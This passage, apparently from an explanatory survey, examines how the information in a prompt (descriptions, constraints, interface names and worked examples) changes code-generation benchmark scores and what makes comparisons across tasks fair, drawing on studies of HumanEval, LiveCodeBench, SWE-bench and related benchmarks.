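# How the information in a prompt changes code-generation results, and what makes comparisons across tasks fair

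## What a coding task tells the model and how the answer is graded

A code-generation benchmark is a collection of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes software. Each task pairs a description of the desired program with tests that check it. An evaluator sends the description to the model, runs the program it returns, and reports the share of tasks on which the program passed. That share depends on both the model's programming skill and the amount of information in the description, which varies widely between benchmarks. Some give the model a single sentence, others give several paragraphs with limits and sample data, and others give a bug report and hundreds of thousands of lines of existing code.

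### Task and prompt

*TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) uses *task* to mean the functionality that someone wants implemented, and *prompt* to mean one particular text that presents the task to a model. In its example, the task is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One prompt might be "Write a function to calculate the n-th element of the Fibonacci sequence"; another might ask for the same function and also define the sequence. A model that saw the sequence many times in training will probably handle either prompt, but a model that never saw it needs the definition, however well it programs. The shorter prompt also doesn't specify whether the sequence starts with 0 or 1, so two competent programmers could write functions that return different numbers for the same n.

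A task can be written as indefinitely many prompts, but most benchmarks contain only one per task. A failure therefore shows only that the model failed with that wording, which is why Tambon and colleagues try every task in 18 wordings.

### The parts of a prompt

*ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) labels the parts of a typical short prompt for a Python function called `has_close_elements`. The signature fixes the function's name, the order and types of its inputs (a list of decimal numbers and a threshold) and the type of its result (true or false). The docstring, a comment below the signature that explains what the function does, contains a one-sentence description: check whether any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. Without that sentence, a reader would have to guess the behaviour from the name.

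Two worked examples follow, each a sample input with its correct output. For the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and a threshold of 0.5, the correct output is false. A worked example specifies the behaviour for one input and shows the exact form of the output, but the model has to infer the general rule. Few-shot demonstrations are other, already solved tasks that an evaluator places before the real one. They show what an answer should look like but contain no information about the real task.

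Programming contests add constraints, which limit the inputs that can occur or the outputs that are accepted. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a contest problem in which the program must find the smallest possible sum of an array of n integers where no two elements add up to k. One constraint requires the integers to be distinct and positive. Without this constraint, the problem has no answer, because negative numbers would let the sum fall without limit. Constraints on input size let a programmer judge which algorithms will finish in time. Contest problems also fix an input and output format, meaning how the program receives data and how it must print its result.

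Interface names are the names of the functions, classes and parameters that the tests use. They may reveal almost nothing about the behaviour, but an otherwise correct program fails if it uses different names, because the tests cannot call it. Du and colleagues therefore supply a fixed outline of the code.

In larger tasks, the prompt comes with a repository, the existing code that a change has to fit. The repository contains much information that wasn't written for the model, such as how the project names things, which helper functions exist and how similar cases already work. The model has to find the relevant part. In *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the repositories average 438,000 lines, while the task descriptions average 195 words.

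The specification is everything in these parts that states what a correct program must do, such as "Return the unique elements in sorted order." A prompt can also contain implementation hints about how to write the program, such as advice to convert the list to a set first.

### Tests, pass@1 and resolution rate

Researchers used to grade generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, since many different programs do the same thing. When they scored correct and incorrect programs for similarity, the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. They instead graded programs with unit tests, which call the program with a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one.

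Most benchmarks keep the grading tests out of the prompt, which stops a model from writing a program that merely returns the listed answers. It also means that the prompt, and the repository if there is one, are the model's only sources of information about how to handle an unusual case. Grading is usually all or nothing. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), for example, counts a problem as solved only if the program passes every test, so one unreasonable test can make a good program fail.

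The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved by a single generated program. Models choose their output partly at random, and one attempt per task gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore generated n = 200 programs for each task, counted the number c that passed, and computed a more general quantity:

pass@k = average over all tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail, so the bracket is the chance that at least one of them passes. When k = 1, the bracket reduces to c/n, the proportion of programs that pass. For Codex, the OpenAI model under study, that proportion was about 0.9 when the task was to add 1 to every element of a list and 0.005 when it was to decode a scrambled string. Across the benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with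 one program each and 70.2% with a hundred each, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing k.

For repository tasks, the corresponding figure is the resolution rate, the share of tasks in which an agent's change passes all the hidden tests. An agent is a model that works in several steps, searching files, editing them and running commands. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the agent receives the repository as it stood before the fix and the text of the bug report or request. The evaluator withholds the tests and the gold patch, which is the code change a human wrote to solve the problem. Some of the tests fail before the fix and should pass after it. Others already pass before the fix and check that the change doesn't break the rest of the software.

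The software that connects an agent to the repository also affects the resolution rate. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4's score on one set of repository tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on that software. A fair comparison of two prompts therefore has to use the same software for both.

### The main benchmarks

HumanEval, which includes `has_close_elements`, is the set of short Python problems that Chen and colleagues released with Codex. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on public code, which already contained solutions to many published problems. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), frontier models exceeded 90% pass@1 on HumanEval by 2024. Large effects on this benchmark therefore mostly concern older or smaller models.

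*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced HumanEval+, which keeps HumanEval's tasks but has about 80 times as many tests. The added tests caught wrong programs that the original ones had missed, and lowered pass@k by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. More tests can also check more cases that a short docstring doesn't mention. Liu and colleagues partly guarded against this by adding explicit conditions on valid input, such as n being positive, and discarding test inputs that broke them.

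Austin, Odena and colleagues introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). Crowdworkers wrote the problems, usually in one sentence, each with three `assert` statements as test cases. Austin and colleagues put all three in the prompt and also used them for grading, so their version has no hidden tests, but Du and colleagues list MBPP's input as natural language alone. One MBPP problem asks for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The tests call this function `check`, a name that appears only in the `assert` statements, so a model given only the description would have to guess it. Two MBPP scores may therefore come from prompts that contain different information.

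ClassEval, by Du and colleagues, asks a model to write whole classes, which are groups of functions that share data, instead of single functions. The model receives a skeleton with the class's name and description and, for each function, a signature, a description and usually worked examples. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) reports that repairing faults in the original release raised the success rate of one model, DeepSeek-V3, from 0.23 to 0.46 when it wrote the classes one function at a time.

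LiveCodeBench takes its problems from three contest websites. Jain and colleagues record each problem's release date so that evaluators can compare models only on problems newer than the models' training data. This avoids contamination, which is exposure to a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. They exclude problems with several correct answers because these cannot be graded against a fixed list of expected outputs.

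Akli and colleagues chose HumanEval and LiveCodeBench because the two specify their tasks so differently. A HumanEval docstring averages 231 characters and has no separate section for constraints or input format, although many docstrings include a worked example or two. A LiveCodeBench prompt contains a full prose description, constraints with value ranges, several samples with explanations, and an input and output format. These parts overlap, so a model that misreads the description may still infer the requirement from a sample.

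SWE-bench consists of real problem reports and feature requests, known as issues, from twelve Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Users wrote them for maintainers who knew the project, without a test suite in mind. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. In 2024 OpenAI hired software developers to screen the tasks for vague issues and unfair tests, and released 500 that passed, with the issue text unchanged, as SWE-bench Verified.

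For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had human writers rewrite each problem statement and add a list of requirements based on the tests, plus the names of functions and classes where the tests depend on them. The requirements describe the expected behaviour and let the agent choose the method. Deng and colleagues therefore describe their scores as measuring how well a model implements a detailed request, not how well it handles ambiguity. OpenAI has since estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken despite these additions.

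A newer benchmark, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), goes back to brief requests. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. For nearly half of the tasks, Pigott tested the grader on additional patches, including alternative solutions and deliberately bad ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the seven models, at 67.3%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model receives | What grades the answer |
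|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (2021) | 164 | Signature and docstring, often with worked examples | 7.7 hidden tests per task on average |
| HumanEval+ (2023) | 164 | As HumanEval | About 764 hidden tests per task |
| MBPP (2021) | 974 | Usually one sentence, with three `assert` statements in the original set-up | The same three statements |
| ClassEval (2023) | 100 | Class skeleton | 33.1 tests per task on average |
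| LiveCodeBench (2024) | 511 from May 2023 to May 2024 | Prose, constraints, format and samples | About 17 tests per task |
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 | Issue and repository | About 121 hidden tests per task |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | 500 | Issue and repository | Hidden tests, after screening |
| SWE-Bench Pro (2025) | 1,865 | Problem statement, requirements, interface names where needed, repository | Hidden tests, after human review |
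| ExpertCrowd-SWE (2026) | 100 | Short request and repository | Weighted criteria with partial credit |

### Three reasons for a failed test

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented prompt:

```python
def top_words(text, k):
    """Return a list of the k most frequent words in the text."""
```

One hidden test runs the program on the text `red blue red` with k = 1, and the correct output is `["red"]`. If the model's program mistakenly sorts the counts from lowest to highest, it returns `["blue"]` and fails. Because the prompt was clear and the test was fair, the failure comes from the model's inability to write the program.

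Another test uses the text `The dog and the cat`, again with k = 1, and expects `["the"]`. The test's author wanted the function to ignore capitalization and count `The` and `the` as one word that occurs twice, but the prompt doesn't mention capitalization. A program that counts them separately finds five words that occur once each, returns the first, `The`, and fails. OpenAI calls a prompt underspecified when it omits a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that a reader cannot reasonably infer. Whether this prompt qualifies is debatable, because many programmers would ignore capitalization without being told.

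Suppose the input is `red blue green red` with k = 2, the test expects `["red", "blue"]`, and the model's program returns `["red", "green"]`. Blue and green each occur once, so both lists fit the description. The test is too strict if its author had no preference about ties, because it rejects a correct program. If the author wanted ties in order of first appearance, the test is sound, but the prompt omits a requirement.

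Each of these programs scores zero on the task and lowers pass@1 by the same amount. Yet a stronger model would fix the sorting mistake, an extra sentence in the prompt would fix the trouble with capitals, and the tie needs a more tolerant test. Liu and colleagues warned in 2023 that vague descriptions can make capable models look incapable, and readers can't tell from the score alone when this has happened.

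Even a before-and-after comparison may not separate the causes of a change in score. Austin and colleagues edited part of MBPP by hand, and on 100 questions that exist in both versions, their model's score rose from 63% to 79%. The model's ability could not account for the rise, but they had repaired vague descriptions, odd signatures and mismatched tests all at once, so the 16-point gain doesn't show how much each repair contributed.

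OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To learn whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those tasks.

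## How scores move when the description gains or loses detail

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a description by changing only its text and keeping the task, tests and model fixed. Some studies cut down an exhaustive description, while others remove or reword one part of a benchmark's own prompt. On short prompts, both approaches produce large changes in pass@1. The evidence on long prompts is harder to interpret, because many individual results can change while the average stays almost the same.

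### From no description to a full one

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, asked why models that do well on HumanEval do worse on ParEval, a family of scientific and parallel-programming benchmarks. The models might lack specialised knowledge, or the prompts might contain too little detail. Their method, PartialOrderEval, tests a model on 41 versions of each problem, ranging from no description to an exhaustive one. They applied it to the 164 HumanEval problems and to two sets of 60 ParEval problems in C++. One ParEval set requires serial code, and the other requires OpenMP, a programming interface for dividing work among processors that share memory.

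Each prompt consists of a preamble with imports and helper functions, a description, and the function's signature. Only the description changes. To produce the fullest version, Zi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the original prompt with its reference solution and asked for a step-by-step account of the solution in all its details. They then shortened that account in three ways:

- **Summaries:** Another model, Qwen3-8B, condensed it to at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words, which makes 7 prompts.
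- **Paragraph sampling:** They kept a random 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the paragraphs, with four samples at each level, which makes 16.
- **Sentence masking:** They cut out one continuous block containing 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences, at four different positions, which makes another 16.

The full description and a prompt with no description bring the total to 41. Zi and colleagues write p₁ <_D p₂ when prompt p₁ has less detail than prompt p₂ by some measure D, such as the word limit. The order is partial because D doesn't rank every pair. It places a 50-word summary below a 100-word one, for instance, but gives no ranking between a summary and a sample of paragraphs. Their hypothesis is that more detail never lowers the score:

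if p₁ <_D p₂, then pass@1(p₁) ≤ pass@1(p₂)

They tested eight open models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Description | HumanEval | ParEval-OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.280 | 0.483 |
| The benchmark's own | 0.866 | 0.667 |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 0.921 | 0.800 |
| Full | 0.860 | 0.967 |

On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from the first few dozen words. The score was already 0.799 at 50 words and 0.860 at 100. It peaked at 200 words, then fell by 0.061, or ten problems, with the full description, so the hypothesis fails at that point. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts contain redundant or distracting material. On the OpenMP problems, the score rose slowly and was still well below its maximum at 200 words. The serial problems were in between, scoring 0.800 with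 the original prompt, 0.867 with 75 words and 0.983 with the full description.

Even with no description, the model solved nearly half of the OpenMP problems, a larger share than on HumanEval. The function names probably explain much of this, because ParEval uses names such as `prefixSum` and `ifft`, which identify well-known algorithms.

A description's completeness matters more than its word count. When Zi and colleagues kept 80% of the paragraphs, the 14B model scored 0.747 on HumanEval, lower than its score with a 50-word summary of the full description. The omitted paragraphs can contain a step that appears nowhere else in the prompt. However, some of the loss may come from disorder, because in their published example the sampling also shuffled the paragraphs and separated headings from their text.

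Smaller models needed more detail to reach the same score, especially on ParEval. With 80% of the paragraphs, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trailed the 14B model by 0.16 on HumanEval and by 0.34 on the OpenMP problems. The apparent gap in ability between two models therefore depends on the task and on how much of the solution the prompt describes.

### Requirements and hints in the full descriptions

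Zi and colleagues conclude that models can score higher on ParEval than on HumanEval if the prompts contain significantly more detail. Their figures support this, but how they made the full descriptions limits what can be concluded from the result.

Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's high scores on the full descriptions are partly built in, because Zi and colleagues used the same model to screen them. They required a pass@1 of at least 0.8 and edited or regenerated 6 serial and 19 OpenMP descriptions that fell short. On the OpenMP set, the model solved 40 of 60 problems with the original prompts and 58 with the final full descriptions. If all 19 rejected drafts had failed, the model would have solved at most 41 problems with the first drafts, hardly more than with the original prompts. The real figure was probably higher, since a draft could miss the threshold and still produce a correct program some of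 the time. The Llama models provide a cleaner check because nobody adjusted the descriptions to suit them, and their curves had a similar shape.

A more serious difficulty is that the full descriptions can add hints about how to implement the solution. One ParEval problem asks for a prefix sum, in which each output is the total of all inputs up to that position. The original prompt names the operation and includes a worked example in which the input 1, 7, 4, 6, 6, 2 becomes 1, 8, 12, 18, 24, 26. This leaves little doubt about what the program must compute. The hard part is computing it in parallel, since each output depends on all the inputs before it. The 25-word summary for the OpenMP version gives a method for doing this: divide the input into chunks, compute local sums, and adjust them using a sequential prefix sum.

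Another problem is to write the inverse of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, given a function for the forward transform. The ten-word summary is "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform." The scaling is partly a requirement, because conventions differ on where to divide by the number of inputs. But the original prompt already settles this with a worked example, in which eight inputs that sum to 4 give a first output of 0.5. The summary drops that example and adds a method for solving the problem. The original prompt and the full description therefore differ in the kind of information they contain as well as the amount.

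To find which kinds of detail might explain the rising scores, Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label every summary using a list of categories, then counted how often each category appeared at each length. Almost every summary stated the goal, even at ten words. Longer summaries more often described the inputs and outputs, the core behaviour, the edge cases (unusual inputs such as an empty list) and the steps of an implementation. The steps describe how to write the program, while the other details mainly describe what it must do. Because these details became more common together, the counts can't show which one raised the scores. To find out, they propose removing each kind of detail separately.

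The rise from 0.667 to 0.967 shows that the model could write OpenMP code when given a plan, but not that the original prompts omitted requirements. With the original prompt, ParEval tests whether a model can devise a parallel method and write it correctly. The full description leaves the model much less of the method to devise.

### Removing one requirement

Akli and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, slightly degrading the benchmark's prompts. They had GPT-5-mini write up to three altered versions of each prompt in HumanEval and in a set of 1,055 recent LiveCodeBench problems. One version removes a single requirement, another replaces precise words and names with vaguer ones, and the third adds typing and formatting errors.

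For example, one HumanEval prompt asks for a function that inserts a number between every two consecutive elements of a list. After the deletion, it asks only for a function that inserts the number into the list. In the vaguer version, the function `intersperse` becomes `place_between` and its parameter `delimeter` (the benchmark's spelling) becomes `filler`. A second model checked whether each alteration followed the rules and approved nearly all the vaguer and misspelled prompts. It approved only 89% of the HumanEval deletions and 85% of the LiveCodeBench deletions, so some deletions didn't remove exactly one requirement.

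Removing a requirement lowered the average pass@1 of ten models by 11.8 points on HumanEval and 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 and 0.2 points, and formatting errors lowered it by 1.5 and 0.4 points. On HumanEval, most programs written from the altered prompts still ran, so the extra failures came mainly from programs that computed the wrong thing.

The published results include GPT-5-mini in the list of models and the table of scores, but the table of individual changes has GPT-4o-mini in its place. Both names almost certainly refer to GPT-5-mini. The GPT-4o-mini row shows a net loss of 16 HumanEval tasks after the deletions, or 9.8 points, which agrees with the 9.7-point drop for GPT-5-mini in the table of scores. The figures for vaguer wording also agree.

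### Redundancy and its limits

Akli and colleagues attribute the contrast between the benchmarks to redundancy, the overlap between the parts of a LiveCodeBench prompt. In their example, the problem asks for the smallest sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Deleting "distinct positive" leaves the description without an answer, but the prompt still includes a sample with n = 5, k = 4 and the answer 18. Since 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18, a reader can work out that the integers must be positive and distinct.

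As further evidence, the researchers measured attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different parts of its input. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the attention fell on the description, while on LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% fell on the input and output format and the samples. These figures cover only the last layer at one position in the text. They are compatible with the redundancy account, but a part of the prompt can receive attention without determining the answer.

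*Less is More* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It removed growing shares of the tokens (words or parts of words) in docstrings and tested five open models with 1.3 to 9.4 billion parameters. With a compression tool called LLMLingua2, the models' average pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 66.1% with the whole docstring to 65.6% with 10% of it removed, 42.7% with 40% removed and 24.0% with no docstring. At the 10% level, the tool mostly deleted words such as "the", "a" and "that". The paper's own method removes tokens that barely affect a small model's prediction of the first piece of code. It cut HumanEval's already short docstrings by 30%, and three of the five models then scored higher than with the full text.

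A docstring's length is a poor guide to its redundancy, which depends on how often it repeats or implies each requirement. BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 practical programming tasks, has long, structured docstrings. Yang and colleagues used 148 of its harder tasks, of which the same five models solved an average of 11.4%. Removing 10% of the tokens with another tool, Selective_Context, reduced this to 5.4%. These are small numbers, roughly 17 solved tasks against 8, but the list of deleted tokens suggests a reason for the drop. The most frequently deleted tokens included "not", "ValueError:" (an error that a program must raise) and "matplotlib." (a plotting library). If a docstring gives such a detail only once, nothing else in the text can replace it.

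BigCodeBench presents its tasks at two levels of detail. In the Complete version, the model continues a piece of code from a structured docstring. In the Instruct version, it writes code from a brief plain-language instruction. The benchmark's leaderboard describes Complete as a test of coding and Instruct as a test of whether a model understands human intentions. A lower Instruct score supports that reading only if the brief instruction contains or implies everything the tests check. If it leaves out an error type or an output format, the score also reflects the missing information. The two versions also differ in form, since the model finishes existing code in one and answers a request in the other.

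### Gains and losses behind a small average

A change of 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench could mean that the deletions affected few tasks, or that they affected many tasks in both directions. Akli and colleagues therefore counted the tasks that each model solved only before a deletion and those it solved only afterwards. The table shows averages per model, with shares calculated from the original scores.

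| | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the original prompt | 120 of 164 | 258 of 1,055 |
| Solved before, failed after a deletion | 24.0 (20% of those solved) | 38.7 (15% of those solved) |
| Failed before, solved after a deletion | 4.7 (11% of those failed) | 29.4 (4% of those failed) |

On LiveCodeBench the gains nearly made up for the losses. Akli and colleagues report a gain-to-loss ratio of 0.89, the mean of the ten models' separate ratios. Dividing the average number of gains by the average number of losses gives 0.76. On HumanEval there was about one gain for every five losses.

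Redundancy in rich prompts protected individual solutions much less than the 0.9-point average suggests. A deletion broke 15% of the LiveCodeBench tasks that a model had solved, not far below the 20% on HumanEval. The averages differ so much mainly because the models had already failed about 800 problems on LiveCodeBench and only 44 on HumanEval, so even a 4% success rate among the LiveCodeBench failures produced many gains to offset the losses.

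Many of these changes may have little to do with missing information. Vaguer wording, meant to keep every requirement, caused failures on 17% of the LiveCodeBench tasks that had been solved with the original prompt, slightly more than the deletions did. On difficult problems, any change to the text may lead a model to write a different program. Akli and colleagues ran each prompt once, always taking the model's most likely next token, and they acknowledge that single changes may reflect variation in the output. If so, part of the redundancy account still holds, because for the average model, losing a requirement on LiveCodeBench did no more damage than rewording the prompt.

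The deletions also removed different kinds of requirements. A phrase like "between every two consecutive elements" determines the correct output for almost any input, while a limit on the size of a number often affects only which algorithms are fast enough. Of the 54 LiveCodeBench problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after a deletion, 36 had lost a range of values or a size limit. If such limits were common among all the deletions, LiveCodeBench prompts may have looked robust partly because the information they lost was less important.

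Akli and colleagues examined those 54 cases by hand. In one, the program must find the length of the shortest route that visits every city in a road network without loops (a tree). The traveller needn't return to the start. A round trip would use every road twice, and skipping the return saves the most when the start and end are as far apart as possible. The answer is therefore twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. Given the original prompt, the model wrote a program that subtracted the longest single road instead. In the sample, the roads add up to 9, the longest road is 4 and the longest path is 7, so the program printed 14 where the correct answer was 11.

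The researchers then deleted the constraint that each road's length lies between 1 and 10⁹. The model now used the general method, searching for the longest path, and solved the problem. They attributed its earlier failure to a memorised shortcut that works only when all roads meet at one city. They thought the model had used it because of the large bound and a note in the sample warning about overflow (numbers too big for the computer's integer type). They found a similar mechanism in 19 of the 54 cases. In another 21, they thought the constraint had prompted the model to read the input in the wrong format.

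These explanations are plausible, but Akli and colleagues arrived at them after seeing the results and describe the study as exploratory. One could test the road-distance explanation by generating many programs from prompts with the bound, without it, and with an unrelated line of similar length deleted instead.

They offer agreement between models as evidence against coincidence, but it is weak evidence that particular constraints mislead models in general. After a deletion, 27 of the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems went from failure to success for at least two of the ten models. If each model's gains had fallen on the problems at random, about 31 would have done so. For vaguer wording, the count was 69, compared with about 58 expected by chance. A model may happen to write a better program after a constraint is deleted, and the data don't establish how often the deletion was the cause.

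### Missing content and poor wording

A prompt may fail because it leaves out information or because it expresses that information badly. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared these explanations using 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a function's signature and three to five tests, then wrote a description of the function. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 had to produce the function from the signature and description, without the tests. If it failed, the student could revise the description and try again.

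One task was to compute a shopping bill with sales tax. A student correctly explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add up the results and apply the tax, but the program generated from that description failed. On the first test, it would have returned about 15.4401 instead of the expected 15.44. The student added a sentence about limiting the result to two decimal places, and the next program passed. The first description was clear, but it lacked a requirement that the tests enforced.

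Lucchetti and colleagues listed the pieces of information, or clues, that each problem called for, usually three to six, and marked which ones appeared in each prompt. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Some of the successes with missing clues came from prompts that listed the answers to the tests, and others from function names that made a clue unnecessary. When a prompt had fewer than half the clues, changing the level of detail in those clues led to success only 11% of the time.

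The difference between 86% and 40% reflects more than the effect of information. Students who included every clue may also have described the task better in other ways. Lucchetti and colleagues also based their list of clues partly on what successful prompts contained, which builds some of the association between clues and success into the measure. Their account of students' revisions helps because it follows the same student on the same problem. In 44 sequences, a student escaped a cycle of repeated failures, 33 times by adding a clue or more detail and 7 times by making a trivial edit.

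To test wording separately, they replaced technical terms in the prompts with other terms that students use, changing one concept at a time, and ran the edited prompts on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the 65 substitutions had little effect, and correcting non-standard terms did not reliably raise scores. The substitutions that lowered scores tended to change the prompt's meaning. Calling a list a "set" was among the worst, since a set is a different data type in Python. Replacing "return" with "print" also lowered scores, because a function that prints its result doesn't return it to the test.

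*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) introduced EvoEval, which includes two GPT-4 rewrites of every HumanEval problem. The verbose version could explain the sample outputs and add hints, while the concise version left out unnecessary details and could drop simple worked examples. Both were supposed to keep the original meaning.

The amount of information in a prompt doesn't by itself explain the scores, because models trained to follow instructions lost an average of 3.4% on the verbose prompts as well as 4.0% on the concise ones. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, gained 0.5% on the verbose prompts and 2.1% on the concise ones. Xia and colleagues suspect that the instruction-trained models had overfitted to HumanEval's exact wording. Another EvoEval set supports this suspicion. GPT-4 made one small change to the requirements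 of each of 100 problems, keeping the difficulty roughly the same, and scores fell by an average of 24.0%. Rewriting a prompt from a well-known benchmark can therefore lower the score by making a memorised solution harder to recall, even if the new version contains every requirement.

Names in a prompt can count as either wording or content. In *Testing LLMs on Code Generation with Varying Levels of Prompt Specificity*, Murr, Grainger and Gao (2023) gave five early chatbots and language models 26 simple problems in several forms. The programs passed 231 of 315 checks when the prompt consisted only of tests with descriptive names, and 200 when a generic label replaced those names.

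Akli and colleagues measured the separate effects of paraphrasing the docstring and changing the function's name on HumanEval. Paraphrasing alone lowered DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's score by 3.1 points, and the full rewrite, which also changed the name, lowered it by another 9.1. For Claude Sonnet 4, the paraphrase raised the score by 0.6 points and the name change lowered it by 7.3. An informative name can specify part of the behaviour, and a familiar one may also help a model recall a solution from training. HumanEval's overlap with training data makes it difficult to distinguish these two explanations.

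### Larger programs and stronger models

Most of these experiments test models from 2024 or earlier on single functions. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) examines classes from real projects, with full, partial or no docstrings, and finds only subtle differences in pass rates. After correction for multiple comparisons, the differences were statistically significant only for Codestral and GPT-4.1 on code that predates the models' training cutoffs, and for DeepSeek-V3 on newer code. The effect could be small because names and structure already convey most of the information in a docstring, or because the models failed on problems that no docstring would fix.

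Making the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a task) more specific doesn't consistently help either, according to *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026). The effect depended on the programming language and on whether the prompt included few-shot demonstrations. Larger code models changed their behaviour more as the instructions became more specific. The lack of a consistent benefit doesn't conflict with the losses that Akli and colleagues measured when they removed a task requirement, because a system prompt can describe the model's general conduct in great detail without adding any task requirements.

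The strongest models in Akli and colleagues' comparison were GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. They solved about 96% of the tasks with the original HumanEval prompts, and each lost 9.7 points when a requirement was removed. The eight open models started from much lower scores and lost 12.3 points on average. Greater ability helped somewhat, perhaps because the stronger models more often filled in the conventional behaviour or recalled the original task. But greater ability can't determine which behaviour is correct when several fit the prompt equally well and the tests accept only one.

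Deleting details from the prompts lowered GPT-5-mini's score on LiveCodeBench from 52.5% to 48.5%, the largest drop of all ten models, even though prompts on this benchmark are supposed to be robust. The deletions broke 19% of the problems it had solved there, compared with 11% on HumanEval. Vaguer wording broke only 11% of its LiveCodeBench solutions and left its score unchanged, which suggests that it had been using some of the deleted constraints. For Claude Sonnet 4, the two changes had similar effects on LiveCodeBench, with deletions breaking 13% of its solutions and vaguer wording breaking 12%. Weaker models had fewer correct solutions to break. StarCoder2-15B solved only 6.8% of the problems with the original prompts and 8.0% after the deletions.

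## What worked examples add, and what happens when they are removed

A worked example can repeat a requirement that the description already states, or it can be the only place where the requirement appears. When Akli and colleagues deleted the words "distinct positive" from a contest problem, a reader could still recover the requirement from the sample. If an example is the only source of a requirement, removing it makes the task much harder, even if the description doesn't change.

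### What an example can convey

Examples often specify the form of a result more exactly than prose does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, reproduce a HumanEval problem in which the function `string_sequence` must return the numbers from 0 to n as a string, separated by spaces. The docstring's example has n = 0 and the result `'0'`. The quotation marks confirm that the result is a string even when it is a single digit, and the value shows what to return for the smallest case.

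An example can also show the layout of the input. *CodeMind* (Liu, Chen and Jabbarvand, 2024) describes a ClassEval method that must find all students with any score below 60. The class stores its students in a dictionary that starts empty, and the description doesn't specify what a student's record contains. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a program that treated each name as leading directly to a set of scores. In the tests, each name leads to a record with a grade, a major and a separate dictionary of courses, so the program compared a piece of text with the number 60 and crashed. When the researchers added one test to the prompt, which showed the layout, the model's new program passed.

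Order is harder to convey. The invented `top_words` prompt from earlier asks for the k most frequent words and doesn't mention ties. Suppose we add an example in which the text `red blue green red` with k = 2 gives `["red", "blue"]`. Blue and green each appear once, so the example shows a tie, but blue comes before green both in the text and in the alphabet. The tie could therefore be broken by either order, and the prompt needs a second example or a short statement of the rule to show which is meant.

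Few-shot demonstrations contain none of this information, but they can still raise scores. Austin and colleagues found that their largest model solved 43.2% of MBPP problems with no demonstrations, 55.2% with one and 59.0% with two, counting a problem as solved if any of the sampled programs passed. The model probably benefited from seeing the form of an answer. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) reports that models struggled to draw general lessons from solutions to similar problems, and benefited much more from explicit information, such as input-output pairs or the helper functions the program needed.

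### Two tasks with opposite results

Tambon and colleagues describe one task that depended heavily on its example and another in which the examples didn't prevent failure. The first is a ClassEval method that must generate an SQL database query to select records within an age range. The original docstring includes an example for ages 20 to 30, with the result `SELECT * FROM table1 WHERE age BETWEEN 20 AND 30;`. All five models solved the task with this prompt.

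The researchers also tried the 18 prompts they had written for the task, none of which contained an example. From the results, they estimated the task's difficulty at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of test items and the ability of test takers together.

SQL allows several ways to write this query. The condition `age >= 20 AND age <= 30` selects the same records as `age BETWEEN 20 AND 30`, but a test that compares the query's text with the `BETWEEN` version will reject it. That test is fair if the prompt includes an example of the expected wording, but too strict if the example is removed, because the prompt no longer shows which form is expected.

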